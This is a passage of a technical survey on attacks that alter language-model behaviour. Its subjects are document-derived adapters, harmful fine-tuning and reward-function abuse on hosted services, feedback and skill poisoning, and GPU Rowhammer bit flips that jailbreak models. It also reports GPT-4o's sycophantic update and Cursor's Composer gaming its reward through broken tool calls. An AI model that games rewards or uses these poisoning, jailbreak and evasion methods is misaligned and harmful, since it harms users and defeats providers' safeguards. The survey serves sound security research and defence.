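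Evidence is mixed on whether an attacker's text can override facts the model already holds. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) finds that when sources disagree, models tend to follow the text in their prompt. It also cites work in which generated adapters failed to replace facts that the model held firmly. A poisoned page would then have trouble changing the model's answer about a country's capital, but could more easily plant a claim about an obscure product. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, 2025) found that converting retrieved documents into adapters made answers more faithful when knowledge conflicted. If "more faithful" means that the answers followed the document over the model's older knowledge, the method would help a false document as much as a true one.

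The closest published attack, *BadEngram* (2026), plants a backdoor in a memory component of some recent models and leaves all other weights unchanged. But the attacker edits the model file, which requires far more access than writing a document.

### How long a poisoned document lasts

An adapter made from a document can stay in use after the question that prompted it has been answered. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generates one adapter per document and reuses it for every later question to save money. Suppose the hosted assistant did this with a page from a shared folder. If someone corrected the page the next day, the assistant would keep using the old adapter until the company generated a new one.

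An attacker can cause lasting effects without changing a model's weights. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that outside content can make assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, store a false memory about a user and act on it in later sessions. But those memories are text, so a user can read and delete them. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, notes that memory held in a model's parameters is often less transparent and harder to edit safely.

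With one adapter per document, the company can at least delete the adapter made from a poisoned document. But storing thousands of adapters is expensive. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) combines several documents into a single adapter of fixed size. It averages the hypernetwork's internal representations of the documents, adds a learned correction and decodes the result once. Every document in the merged adapter can then affect every answer that uses it, and to remove one document, the company has to merge the others again. Averaging also works against the attacker, since one poisoned document among ten supplies only a tenth of the average, although the correction could restore some of its influence.

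Existing defences fit this arrangement badly. Munir and colleagues' filter compares passages with a particular question, but a company that converts documents in advance doesn't have the question yet. A check that looks only for hidden instructions could still run before conversion.

Inspecting the adapter's weights might not work either, because generated adapters differ from trained ones. Yang and colleagues found that the weight changes from two hypernetworks were 5 to 34 times as large as those from ordinary fine-tuning on the same passages. Generated adapters for unrelated passages also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.89 for one hypernetwork, while fine-tuned adapters were nearly perpendicular. A detector calibrated on trained adapters would need new thresholds, and nobody has yet published a collection of poisoned generated adapters for setting them.

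### When the provider keeps the weights

A hosted fine-tuning service offers the same capability, but the weight changes persist. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains on them, and the new weights stay available for as many requests as the customer wants. Hosted fine-tuning is T without the reset that would follow it in test-time training.

Antonelli and colleagues imitated test-time training with Tinker, a commercial service that trains LoRA adapters and lets customers set the rank, step size and number of steps. They used one fixed configuration and did not tune it for Tinker.

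| Model | Trained on | ASR@10 after 5 steps | ASR@10 after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Five examples | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | An opening | 88% | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | Five examples | 56% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | An opening | 86% | 100% |

Each attack cost less than two dollars. The attacks failed with fewer than five steps, and training on the prompt alone had no effect on either model. The drop from 56% to 2% for Qwen3 8B probably means the extra steps broke its answers, since broken answers count as failures.

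Both models have public weights, so an attacker with suitable hardware could train a private copy without the service. The experiment shows that this service didn't block the training and that a customer needs neither the hardware nor much money. Outsiders can change a closed model's weights only through the provider's service, and the experiment can't show how well such a provider would screen the same request.

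A customer who gets one harmful fine-tuned adapter past the provider's checks can use it indefinitely, whereas a user of test-time training has to pass the checks with every request because each update is temporary. The provider can spend an hour testing an adapter before deploying it, but has only seconds to check a test-time update while the user waits. The perplexity comparison suits both cases because it needs only the weights from before and after the update.

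Screening the training data is a weaker safeguard. The requests in these attacks were openly harmful, and a filter could have caught them. But Antonelli and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhixin Xie, Xurui Song and Jun Luo in which fine-tuning on ten harmless examples was enough to jailbreak a model. A filter for dangerous text would not flag those examples.

Fine-tuning also puts people other than the customer at risk when the training data comes from many contributors. The attacker in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) adds examples that train a model to include biased content in its answers on one task, such as summarising. The attacker can't edit the base weights, change the training method, choose the order of the examples or see the instructions that the finished model receives. Everyone who uses the model for that task gets the biased answers until someone retrains it.

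Contributors can also attack the owner of the rest of the training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how poisoned contributions on chosen topics can make a fine-tuned model reveal proprietary examples it was trained on. The study covers contributors who submit data directly and those who only interact with a hosted service. In both settings, the poisoned models' perplexity was mostly the same as a clean model's, and their answer quality, measured by overlap with reference texts, usually differed by less than one point out of 100. A company that tested only the new model's performance would therefore have no reason to withdraw it.

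## Can an attacker steer a model through its rewards?

In reinforcement learning, an attacker may be able to influence which prompts the model is given, how people rate its answers, or the program that scores each answer, but can't write the answers that the model trains on.

Researchers have tested all three routes. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, added prompts to the set a model was training on. *LLM Hypnosis* tested an ordinary user's ratings, combined with prompts the user chose. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, supplied their own scoring program as customers of a commercial training service. None of the three tested an outsider who tampers with a provider's own scoring program.

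### Rewarding the most common answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) needs neither human ratings nor known answers. For each prompt x, the model samples a number of answers, and the software extracts a short label from each one, such as the final number in a maths solution. It then treats the most common label, ŷ, as correct. The reward for an answer y is

r(y) = 1 if its label is ŷ, and 0 otherwise.

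The weights θ then move in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y | x) ],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the answer y, and E is the average over sampled answers. The term ∇log π(y | x) is the change in weights that makes y more likely, so the update pushes the model towards the answers that earned a reward.

Khattar and colleagues used a common variant called GRPO, which replaces r with

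A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

computed over the answers to the same prompt. An answer outside the majority now has a negative A, so the update makes it less likely. If all the answers agree, every reward equals the mean and the prompt changes nothing.

Suppose a model answers a harmful request 64 times, complying in 38 answers and refusing in 26. If the compliant answers all share a label, that label wins the vote. The mean reward is then 38/64, or 0.59, which gives A ≈ 0.83 for each compliant answer and A ≈ −1.21 for each refusal, so the model becomes more likely to comply.

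But answers to a harmful request rarely end the same way. Khattar and colleagues' software used the last token of each answer as its label, and refusals tend to end in stock phrases. If the 38 compliant answers all have different labels, each label gets one vote, and the label shared by the 26 refusals wins. Each refusal then has an A of 1.21 and each compliant answer has an A of −0.83, so training teaches the model to refuse even though it complied in most of its answers. Compliance wins outright only if at least 27 of the 38 compliant answers share a label.

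The vote can also mislead when nobody interferes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of error: the model's most common answer may be wrong, or a limited sample may by chance favour a less common one. For example, a model that complies 55% of the time will refuse more often than it complies in about 18% of samples of 64 answers.

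### Adding harmful prompts

Khattar and colleagues ran TTRL on competition maths problems with five chat models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They then added six jailbreak prompts for every ten maths problems, drawing the jailbreaks from one of three collections at a time. Before and after training, they used a safety classifier to judge each model's answers to other prompts from the same collection.

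The attack success rate (ASR) fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, stayed at 1% in one, and rose in one. The table shows the results for a collection of jailbreaks designed for Llama 3 8B. These results include the largest fall and the only rise. The last two columns give accuracy on the maths problems after training.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Maths accuracy, no jailbreaks added | Maths accuracy, jailbreaks added |
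|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 74% | 0% | 14.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 82% | 94% | 37.7% | 36.0% |
| Llama 1B | 18% | 0% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3B | 8% | 0% | 31.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 8B | 90% | 88% | 14.0% | 0.0% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whatever the model already tends to do, so safe models become safer and vulnerable ones more harmful. The evidence that vulnerable models become more harmful is thin. Of the three combinations that started with an ASR above 50%, one rose from 82% to 94%, another fell from 90% to 88%, and the third fell from 74% to zero. The way the software assigns labels explains the drop to zero better than amplification does, because identical refusals can win a vote that they would lose if all compliant answers were counted together. Khattar and colleagues give the same reason to explain why safety rose more than harm did.

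Some of the gains in safety may not come from the added prompts. Llama 3B's attack success rate on one collection fell from 35% to 5% when it trained on maths alone, but only to 16% when it also trained on jailbreaks. The starting rates for the same model and collection also differ by up to 18 percentage points between two of the experiments, so changes of a few points mean little.

The loss of accuracy is more consistent. Adding jailbreaks left the model 1.5 to 14 points worse at maths than ordinary TTRL did in all 15 combinations, even though Khattar and colleagues trained it for longer so that it would see as many maths problems. Several models ended up worse than before training. In the logs, they reused stock phrases whatever the question, and Llama 1B often called a problem a classic and gave the answer as zero.

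Jailbreak prompts are therefore more useful to an attacker who wants to degrade a service than to one who wants forbidden answers. To harm other users, the attacker also needs the provider to pool prompts from different users and keep the resulting weights.

### Harmless prompts and paired requests

Ordinary instructions weakened refusals more reliably than jailbreaks. When Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreaks with 50 harmless instructions from a public dataset, the attack success rate on one jailbreak collection rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 percentage points. The largest rise was in Llama 3B, from 4% to 20%. Maths accuracy was again lower than with ordinary test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), by 0.4 to 14.6 points.

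They suggest that the training rewards the model for following instructions in general, including harmful ones, but they did not test this explanation directly. A filter for dangerous content would let these prompts through, just as it would let through the harmless examples used in supervised training.

Khattar and colleagues also designed prompts that combine a harmful request with a maths problem and require an answer to both. This avoids the problem of scattered labels, since every answer can end with the same number. The reward depends only on that number, so an answer that solves the maths gets the same reward whether it complies with the harmful request or refuses it. Compliance can then become more common if refusals tend to leave out the maths as well.

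Training on these prompts raised Llama 8B's attack success rate on a separate jailbreak collection from 1% to 45%, while its maths accuracy fell to 3.3%. Harmful compliance also rose in both Qwen models. But these runs used only the paired prompts, so the attacker supplied all the training prompts rather than three in eight.

The result also depended on which jailbreaks went into the pairs. The 45% came from jailbreaks that already worked on Llama 8B about 90% of the time. When Khattar and colleagues built the pairs from a collection that rarely worked on Llama 8B, the model's ASR rose for the first 100 steps and then returned to normal. Pairs built from the Llama jailbreaks didn't make the Qwen model they tested more harmful, but did stop its maths from improving.

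A simple filter gave no reward when the winning label was not a number. With this filter, Qwen 0.5B stayed about as safe under ordinary jailbreaks and kept its gains in maths. The filter failed against the paired prompts in both Qwen models because the answers to those prompts end in a number. A better filter would have to check the whole answer before rewarding it, which requires a safety judge that the attacker can't fool.

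### Voting for false answers

TTRL rewards agreement, so a user can influence the outcome only through the prompt. A service that learns from ratings also lets the user choose which answer to reward. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* can upvote a falsehood only after the model has stated it, so they use prompts that make the model give either a true statement or a false one at random.

A little calculus shows why chance helps. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p, and only that answer earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is then p. If z is the log-odds of the false answer, log(p/(1 − p)), the gradient is

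dp/dz = p(1 − p).

If p is the probability that the model states the falsehood, p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is one half, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. A model that almost never states the falsehood gives little to reward, and one that nearly always does has little room to do so more often. The prompts produced the false statement 43% of the time with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen 2.5 7B and 68% with Zephyr 7B. The GPT-5 test involved no training.

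In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr 7B on 2,000 rated answers, 10% from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ratings. To find an upper limit, they first gave the attacker privileged access to write false answers directly into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open ones.

An ordinary user did less well. On two-option questions about invented creatures, the model picked the false answer 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after it, or 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question they wanted to corrupt. Random guessing would give 50%, so the weaker attack mostly removed the model's preference for the truth without making it prefer the falsehood. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

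The attack hardly worked on facts and news when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it stated the falsehood 16% of the time.

Insecure code was easier to implant. After the standard attack, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended programming tasks did not check that a website was genuine, which leaves the connection open to interception. In multiple-choice questions, the model preferred the insecure code 53% of the time. The researchers suggest that strengthening an existing behaviour is easier than teaching the model a new fact that contradicts its existing knowledge. This makes insecure code a better option than propaganda for an attacker, and a developer who copies the code may not notice the flaw.

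These results depend on the training method. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from individual up or down votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the model chose the false option in 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open answers. This effect is much weaker than with KTO, although the researchers call the two comparable.

Honest ratings diluted the attack surprisingly little. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The researchers think this is because the attacker's votes all push in one direction, while other people's votes concern other subjects and don't cancel them. Nobody has shown that this holds at the scale of a commercial service, but if it does, a provider can't rely on its number of users for protection.

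The researchers simulated the whole pipeline. They assembled the feedback log themselves, with an upvote for each poisoned answer and a downvote for the healthy alternative, and trained models with 7 billion weights. A real provider might discard suspicious prompts, limit how much one account contributes, or combine ratings with other rewards. It would need some such safeguard, because the attack barely changed scores on a general knowledge test, so that test would not have revealed it.

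### Products that learn from their users

Ratings from ordinary users have already helped make a widely used model worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, released on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

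The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company's test results looked good before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a release, and it released the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

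This is good evidence that user feedback can affect everyone who uses a deployed model and that the change can pass review. It is weaker evidence about attacks. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unknown how much the ratings alone contributed. No one was trying to cause the problem, which arose because many sincere users liked agreeable answers.

Other companies now train on user behaviour continuously. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit in its code editor. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a new version, watches which suggestions people accept, and has data for the next update within two hours.

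A simplified version of its reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If people accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to show suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many hostile users it would take to change this. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain suggestion 20% of the time, so the model should not show it. If a share f of the people who see it are attackers who always accept, the acceptance rate becomes 0.2(1 − f) + f, which passes 25% once f exceeds one sixteenth. That could mean thousands of accounts for a popular function, but only four for code that 50 people write. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and the calculation assumes that the model can tell this situation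 from others.

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns their reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. Compared with an earlier version, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied reply.

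Gaps in Cursor's scoring rules led its Composer model to learn unwanted behaviour without an attacker. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because these calls were never penalised. Another gap favoured asking questions over making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

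Neither account reports an attack or how much one user can influence an update. Besides giving misleading reactions, a user could in principle send false signals, because data collection starts in software on their own computer, which they might be able to modify. Testing before each release should catch broad damage, but an attack on a narrow subject could pass the tests, as the insecure code in *LLM Hypnosis* suggests. Frequent updates spread the effects of bad training faster, but also let the company correct them faster.

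Bad feedback can be more damaging when a model learns from one person. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated small personal assistants that work by day and train overnight on attempts the user seemed to like. One version counted polite thanks as approval, and three of its five assistants collapsed after training on those mislabeled attempts on the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, assistants did worse the more failed attempts they had trained on, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

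In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see whether the assistant had completed their request, and 80% of the examples it learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for. Nobody in these simulations meant harm, but a hostile user could deliberately give the same misplaced praise, and it would look like ordinary politeness.

### Supplying the reward function

Some services let the customer write the program that scores answers. The customer then controls both the prompts and the rewards, while the provider generates the answers and updates the weights. Huang and colleagues tested this on Tinker, the service that Antonelli and colleagues used for supervised training. They supplied harmful requests and a reward model that gives higher scores to more harmful answers. This cost as little as $20.

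The table shows the harmfulness of GPT-OSS 20B's answers on three benchmarks, as scored by another language model.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.34 | 53.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |

The training prompts came from BeaverTails, so the larger rises on the other two benchmarks show that the change was general. The model also answered a question about a type of software attack absent from the training data. Its written reasoning switched from planning to refuse to planning to comply, even though the reward model received only the final answers. But the sample answer Huang and colleagues print is generic and partly garbled.

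The customer doesn't need to write any harmful answers, so screening the data for them would find nothing. Huang and colleagues also cite concurrent studies in which this kind of training damaged safety more than supervised fine-tuning did, and one in which a single prompt was enough to damage it.

The Bait defence tests the reward function. The provider mixes a few openly harmful answers from another model with the customized model's answers and sends them all to the customer's program for scoring. If the harmful answers score higher on average, the provider reverses the rewards so that training makes harmful answers less likely.

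A customer who knows about the defence can try to evade it by giving zero to the answers that look most like bait. Huang and colleagues found that this lets more harmful scoring go undetected, but the customer also ends up giving zero to some of the model's own harmful answers. This lowers the average the customer needs to raise and removes rewards that were meant to make the model harmful. In their analysis, at most around 30% of harmful scoring escapes detection.

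The defence works because the provider knows what a harmful answer looks like. It would probably miss a reward function that favours insecure code or a false claim about a company, unless the provider happened to plant answers with the same fault.

### Agents that store experience as text

Many AI agents learn without changing any weights. They write lessons from past tasks into notes or reusable instructions called skills, and read them before later tasks. An outsider who influences those tasks can influence the lessons. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) contrasts this attack with earlier poisoning through feedback, which put the backdoor into the model's weights.

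*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who can only submit practice tasks, each with a reference answer. The agent learns partly from whether it got the task right, so supplying the reference answers also gives the attacker some control over the feedback. The tasks lead the agent to write into its own skills a rule that takes effect when a trigger appears.

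With 20 poisoned tasks, agents based on the model Kimi-K2.5 carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour in 79.6% of later tasks that contained the trigger. Accuracy on tasks without the trigger fell by only 1.1 points on average. Making the agent give wrong answers was harder, but in one test the attack corrupted 80% of the answers that Kimi-K2.5 would otherwise have got right and 54% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker had access to the original practice tasks and could run a copy of the learning process to refine the poisoned ones. The attacker also had to get the trigger into the victim's later tasks.

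*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker submits unusual problems with correct solutions that don't work elsewhere, and warns of disaster if the agent uses any other method. The agent then tends to adopt that method as a general rule. The attack needs no trigger or false information. With GPT-4o, it succeeded 59% of the time in maths, 52% in medicine and 72% in tool use, where it made the agent waste money on unnecessary calls.

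Without the warnings, the attack's success rate fell to between 10% and 18%. The attack also had little effect when most of the experience the agent reviewed at one time came from normal cases. This seriously limits the attack on a busy shared service, where one user supplies a small part of the material. An automated auditor that looked for false or harmful content reduced the success rate in maths only from 59% to 40%, because each case was correct on its own.

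A poisoned skill is text, like the false memories that outsiders can plant in chat assistants, so an operator can delete the bad rule and keep the other lessons. If reinforcement learning has trained the bad behavior into the weights, the operator usually has to return to an earlier version of them and lose everything the model has learned since.

*vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attempts a task and, when it fails, gets written feedback from a supervising model. A hypernetwork turns this feedback into a LoRA adapter for the next attempt. On an online shopping test, this did 18.2% better than a method that keeps written feedback in the prompt.

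Wen and colleagues did not test attacks. A web page that causes the agent to fail in a particular way could influence the supervisor's feedback and, through it, the next adapter. If agents follow lessons more reliably when those lessons are in the weights, they may also follow poisoned lessons more reliably. Each new adapter normally replaces the last one, but Wen and colleagues also merged adapters from separate tasks into a permanent one that improved performance on new tasks. A poisoned lesson that survived merging could affect tasks the attacker had never interfered with.

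## Can an attacker change weights in memory or on disk?

Researchers have flipped individual bits of a running model's weights using an ordinary program on the same graphics card. Changing the model's file on disk takes less skill, provided the attacker can access it.

### How reading memory can change it

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a row also disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. If a program reads one row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer. It bypasses the usual separation between programs, because the attacker's program never accesses the row that changes.

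Newer chips tend to need fewer reads. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites minimums of about 139,000 reads for DDR3, an older type of computer memory, 10,000 for its successor DDR4, and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type. Manufacturers have added circuits that refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows early, but they can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have learned to overload them.

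The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the mantissa m, which holds the digits. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, give the example of a weight of about −0.1094, or −1.75 × 2⁻⁴.

| Bit flipped | Sign, exponent, mantissa | Value |
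|---|---|---|
| None | 1 01011 1100000000 | −0.1094 |
| One mantissa bit | 1 01011 1110000000 | −0.1172 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1 11011 1100000000 | −7,168 |

The highest exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so turning it on multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. This bit is off in any weight between −2 and 2, and most weights are in that range. A layer adds up thousands of products, and one product with a weight of −7,168 can outweigh all the others.

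Some models store weights as 8-bit integers, which have no exponent, so flipping one bit changes the stored integer by at most 128. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) notes that attacks on such models typically need more bit flips.

### From image classifiers to graphics cards

The first studies of this kind attacked image classifiers. In 2019, *Terminal Brain Damage* simulated bit flips and found that flipping the highest exponent bit of a single weight could cut a classifier's accuracy by up to 99%. Later studies used flips to plant backdoors or force particular mistakes. These models were small, with at most 87 million weights by Coalson and colleagues' count. The hardware attacks also targeted computers' main memory, whereas language models mostly run on graphics cards (GPUs), many of which have their own memory.

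In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete GPU. Their target was an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They tested four memory banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that would flip. They found none on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory.

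They then used four of these bits, one at a time, against five image classifiers. Two of the four lined up with the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. Flipping either one cut ResNet50's accuracy, for example, from 80% to below 0.1%. The other two lined up with mantissa bits and changed each model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The attacker had to run a program on the same card as the victim, and the card's memory software had to reassign freed memory immediately to the next program that requested memory. Error correction also had to be off. NVIDIA's option for dividing a card's memory between customers would have blocked this attack, as would its confidential computing mode, which reserves the whole card for one customer.

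The attacks published in 2026 target page tables, which record where in memory each program's data is. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) flips a bit in one of the attacker's own page-table entries so that the entry points to another page table. The attacker can then edit that table to reach any address in the GPU's memory. On an A6000, this let the attacker copy a language model's weights and another program's secret keys, and eventually take control of the whole computer.

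GPUBreach affects how attackers should be ranked by what they can change, because it shows that on a vulnerable card, someone who can flip a few bits at fixed positions can gain full write access. It also shows that the weights may not be the best target. Changing one branch in the code of NVIDIA's maths library, in the card's memory, cut classifiers' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the weights would not have detected this attack, because it didn't change them.

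GDDRHammer and a similar attack, GeForge, also give the attacker control of the host computer. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that both need the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, to be off. GPUBreach works even when it is on. Hu and colleagues tested 25 GPUs and found nearly all the A6000s among them vulnerable. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that GeForge also flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, while cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory resisted.

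### How far error correction helps

NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer is to turn on error-correcting memory (ECC). For every 16 bytes of data, the card appears to store one extra byte, which lets it repair one flipped bit or detect two. Three flipped bits can look like one, in which case the card mistakenly flips a fourth, correct bit and continues running. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slows some programs by up to 10%. GPUBreach reports that two cloud companies leave it off by default on cards of this type.

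ECC works well as long as two flips rarely land in the same 16 bytes. If n flips land at random among B blocks of that size, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about

n² / 2B.

Four banks of an A6000 hold about 33.6 million blocks. At GDDRHammer's average of 129 flips per bank, n is 516 and the formula gives 0.004 pairs, so ECC would almost certainly correct every error. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to hammer much harder and flipped about 57,000 bits in four banks. The formula predicts 49 pairs for that many flips, and they found 53. The number of pairs grows with the square of n, so 111 times as many flips produce about 12,300 times as many pairs.

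With ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one that it corrected wrongly. An uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The attack could cause about one an hour, which would make a cloud machine unavailable for nearly a quarter of the time.

They also took control of the host computer with ECC on. The wrongly corrected error allowed this even with the IOMMU on. With the IOMMU off, some of the detected errors also allowed it, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it stops. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack took under two minutes.

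| Attack | Flips per bank on an A6000 | Protections that had to be off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2 | ECC | Classifier accuracy cut from 80% to below 0.1% |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | ECC | Access to all GPU memory, then control of the host |
| GDDRHammer | 129 | ECC and IOMMU | Access to all GPU and host memory |
| GPUThor | 14,311, with ECC off | None | Crashes and control of the host |

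All four attacks used real hardware. ECC is still worth turning on, since it stops the first three and turns most of GPUThor's multi-bit errors into crashes, which an operator will notice. The ECC tests used only one card. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards tested, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM, the memory in most data-centre GPUs.

An operator can also watch the card's count of corrected errors, which should rise sharply during an attack. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Stronger error-correcting codes would handle more flips per block, but they would use even more memory and slow the card further.

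### Flipping bits in a language model

To jailbreak a language model this way, an attacker has to find a few useful bits among billions of weights. Coalson and colleagues search on their own copy of the model. They use gradients to find weights whose change would make harmful answers more likely, flip the bit that helps most without much damage to ordinary answers, and repeat. They choose bits one at a time because each flip changes which bit would help most next. Finding 25 bits in a model with 7 billion weights takes about nine days on one GPU.

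The first tests were simulations that assumed an attacker could flip any bit. Across ten models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, 5 to 25 flips raised the average share of harmful requests answered from 9% to 90%. Accuracy on general tests fell by 2.3 percentage points. In Llama 2 7B, ten flips raised the share from 1% to 63%, and 25 raised it to 87%.

They then made the flips on a real A6000 with ECC off. They found only ten bits that would flip, and only two were in useful positions. But the sharing software they assumed moves idle models out of the card's memory and back, so they could place a different weight on the same faulty cell each time. With 19 to 25 flips, five models answered 69% to 91% of harmful requests. The change affects everyone who uses that copy of the model and lasts until the operator reloads it.

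This attack seems to work differently from removing the refusal direction, which changed billions of weights and succeeded 80% of the time on the same ten models. In the model examined, harmful requests still produced activations that pointed along the refusal direction almost as strongly as before. A monitor that checks only for a weakened refusal direction could therefore miss the attack.

### How much the attacker needs to know

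The search requires the victim model's exact weights, which anyone can download if the model is open. To test whether an attacker could succeed without them, Coalson and colleagues flipped bits in one model at positions they had found by searching another.

| Bits found in | Bits flipped in | Harmful requests answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before its last stage of training | Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 70% |
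| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Llama 2 7B | 1% | 49% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 18% | 20% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2 7B | 14% | 16% |

The attack carried over in the first two pairs, which share their original training, but the flips had almost no effect in the third, which shares only an architecture. A company that fine-tunes a public model in secret is therefore still exposed, while one that trains its own model from scratch is much safer from this attack.

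*Invisible Hands* reports that knowing the architecture is enough, but its attacker mainly wants to make the model fail, which is easier than making it comply while keeping its answers coherent. The attacker finds the layer that most changes the spread of the activations, then looks in that layer for large weights that receive large inputs. The search uses no gradients, so it needs about a tenth of the memory of earlier searches. The same positions worked across tasks and after fine-tuning. The tests covered six models stored in 8 or 4 bits per weight.

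Guo and colleagues aim for more precise control. Their attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as naming William Henry Harrison as the first US president, and looks for bit flips that make the model give that answer without disturbing its other answers. The attack takes fewer than 50 flips but requires the exact weights. Both this study and *Invisible Hands* calculate which bits to flip and assume that Rowhammer, an existing hardware attack, can flip them.

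Causing a general failure takes very few bit flips. Guo and colleagues cite a search called GenBFA, from *AttentionBreaker*, that needed only three, and another that severely damaged Qwen3 14B with one. Such failures often produce nonsense that users notice at once. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) instead look for flips that make the answers worse but keep the text natural. These methods choose which bits to flip, but don't show that an attacker could flip them on a particular card.

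Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report that an attack program they ran remotely on a victim's machine flipped one bit in 31.7 seconds, which cut a model's accuracy from 73.5% to zero. Another single-bit flip made a model output a statement that humans should be exterminated.

The hardware part of this claim needs more support. The paper reports an attack frequency of 464.3 times per second. If that counts individual reads, it amounts to about 30 per 64-millisecond refresh period, but even the most sensitive memory cited above needs thousands. The figure makes sense only if it counts whole rounds of hammering. Yan and colleagues also find that smaller models are easier to damage, whereas Coalson and colleagues found no clear link between model size and the success of their jailbreak.

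### Detecting flipped weights

One defence is to force every weight back into its layer's original range before each answer. In a test on three models, this cut the success of PrisonBreak's flips from 87% to 10%. When the attacker chose flips that stayed within the range, success rose to 70%. A prompt telling the model to consider the user's intention before answering cut success from 89% to 8%, but success returned to 89% when the attacker searched for flips with that prompt in place.

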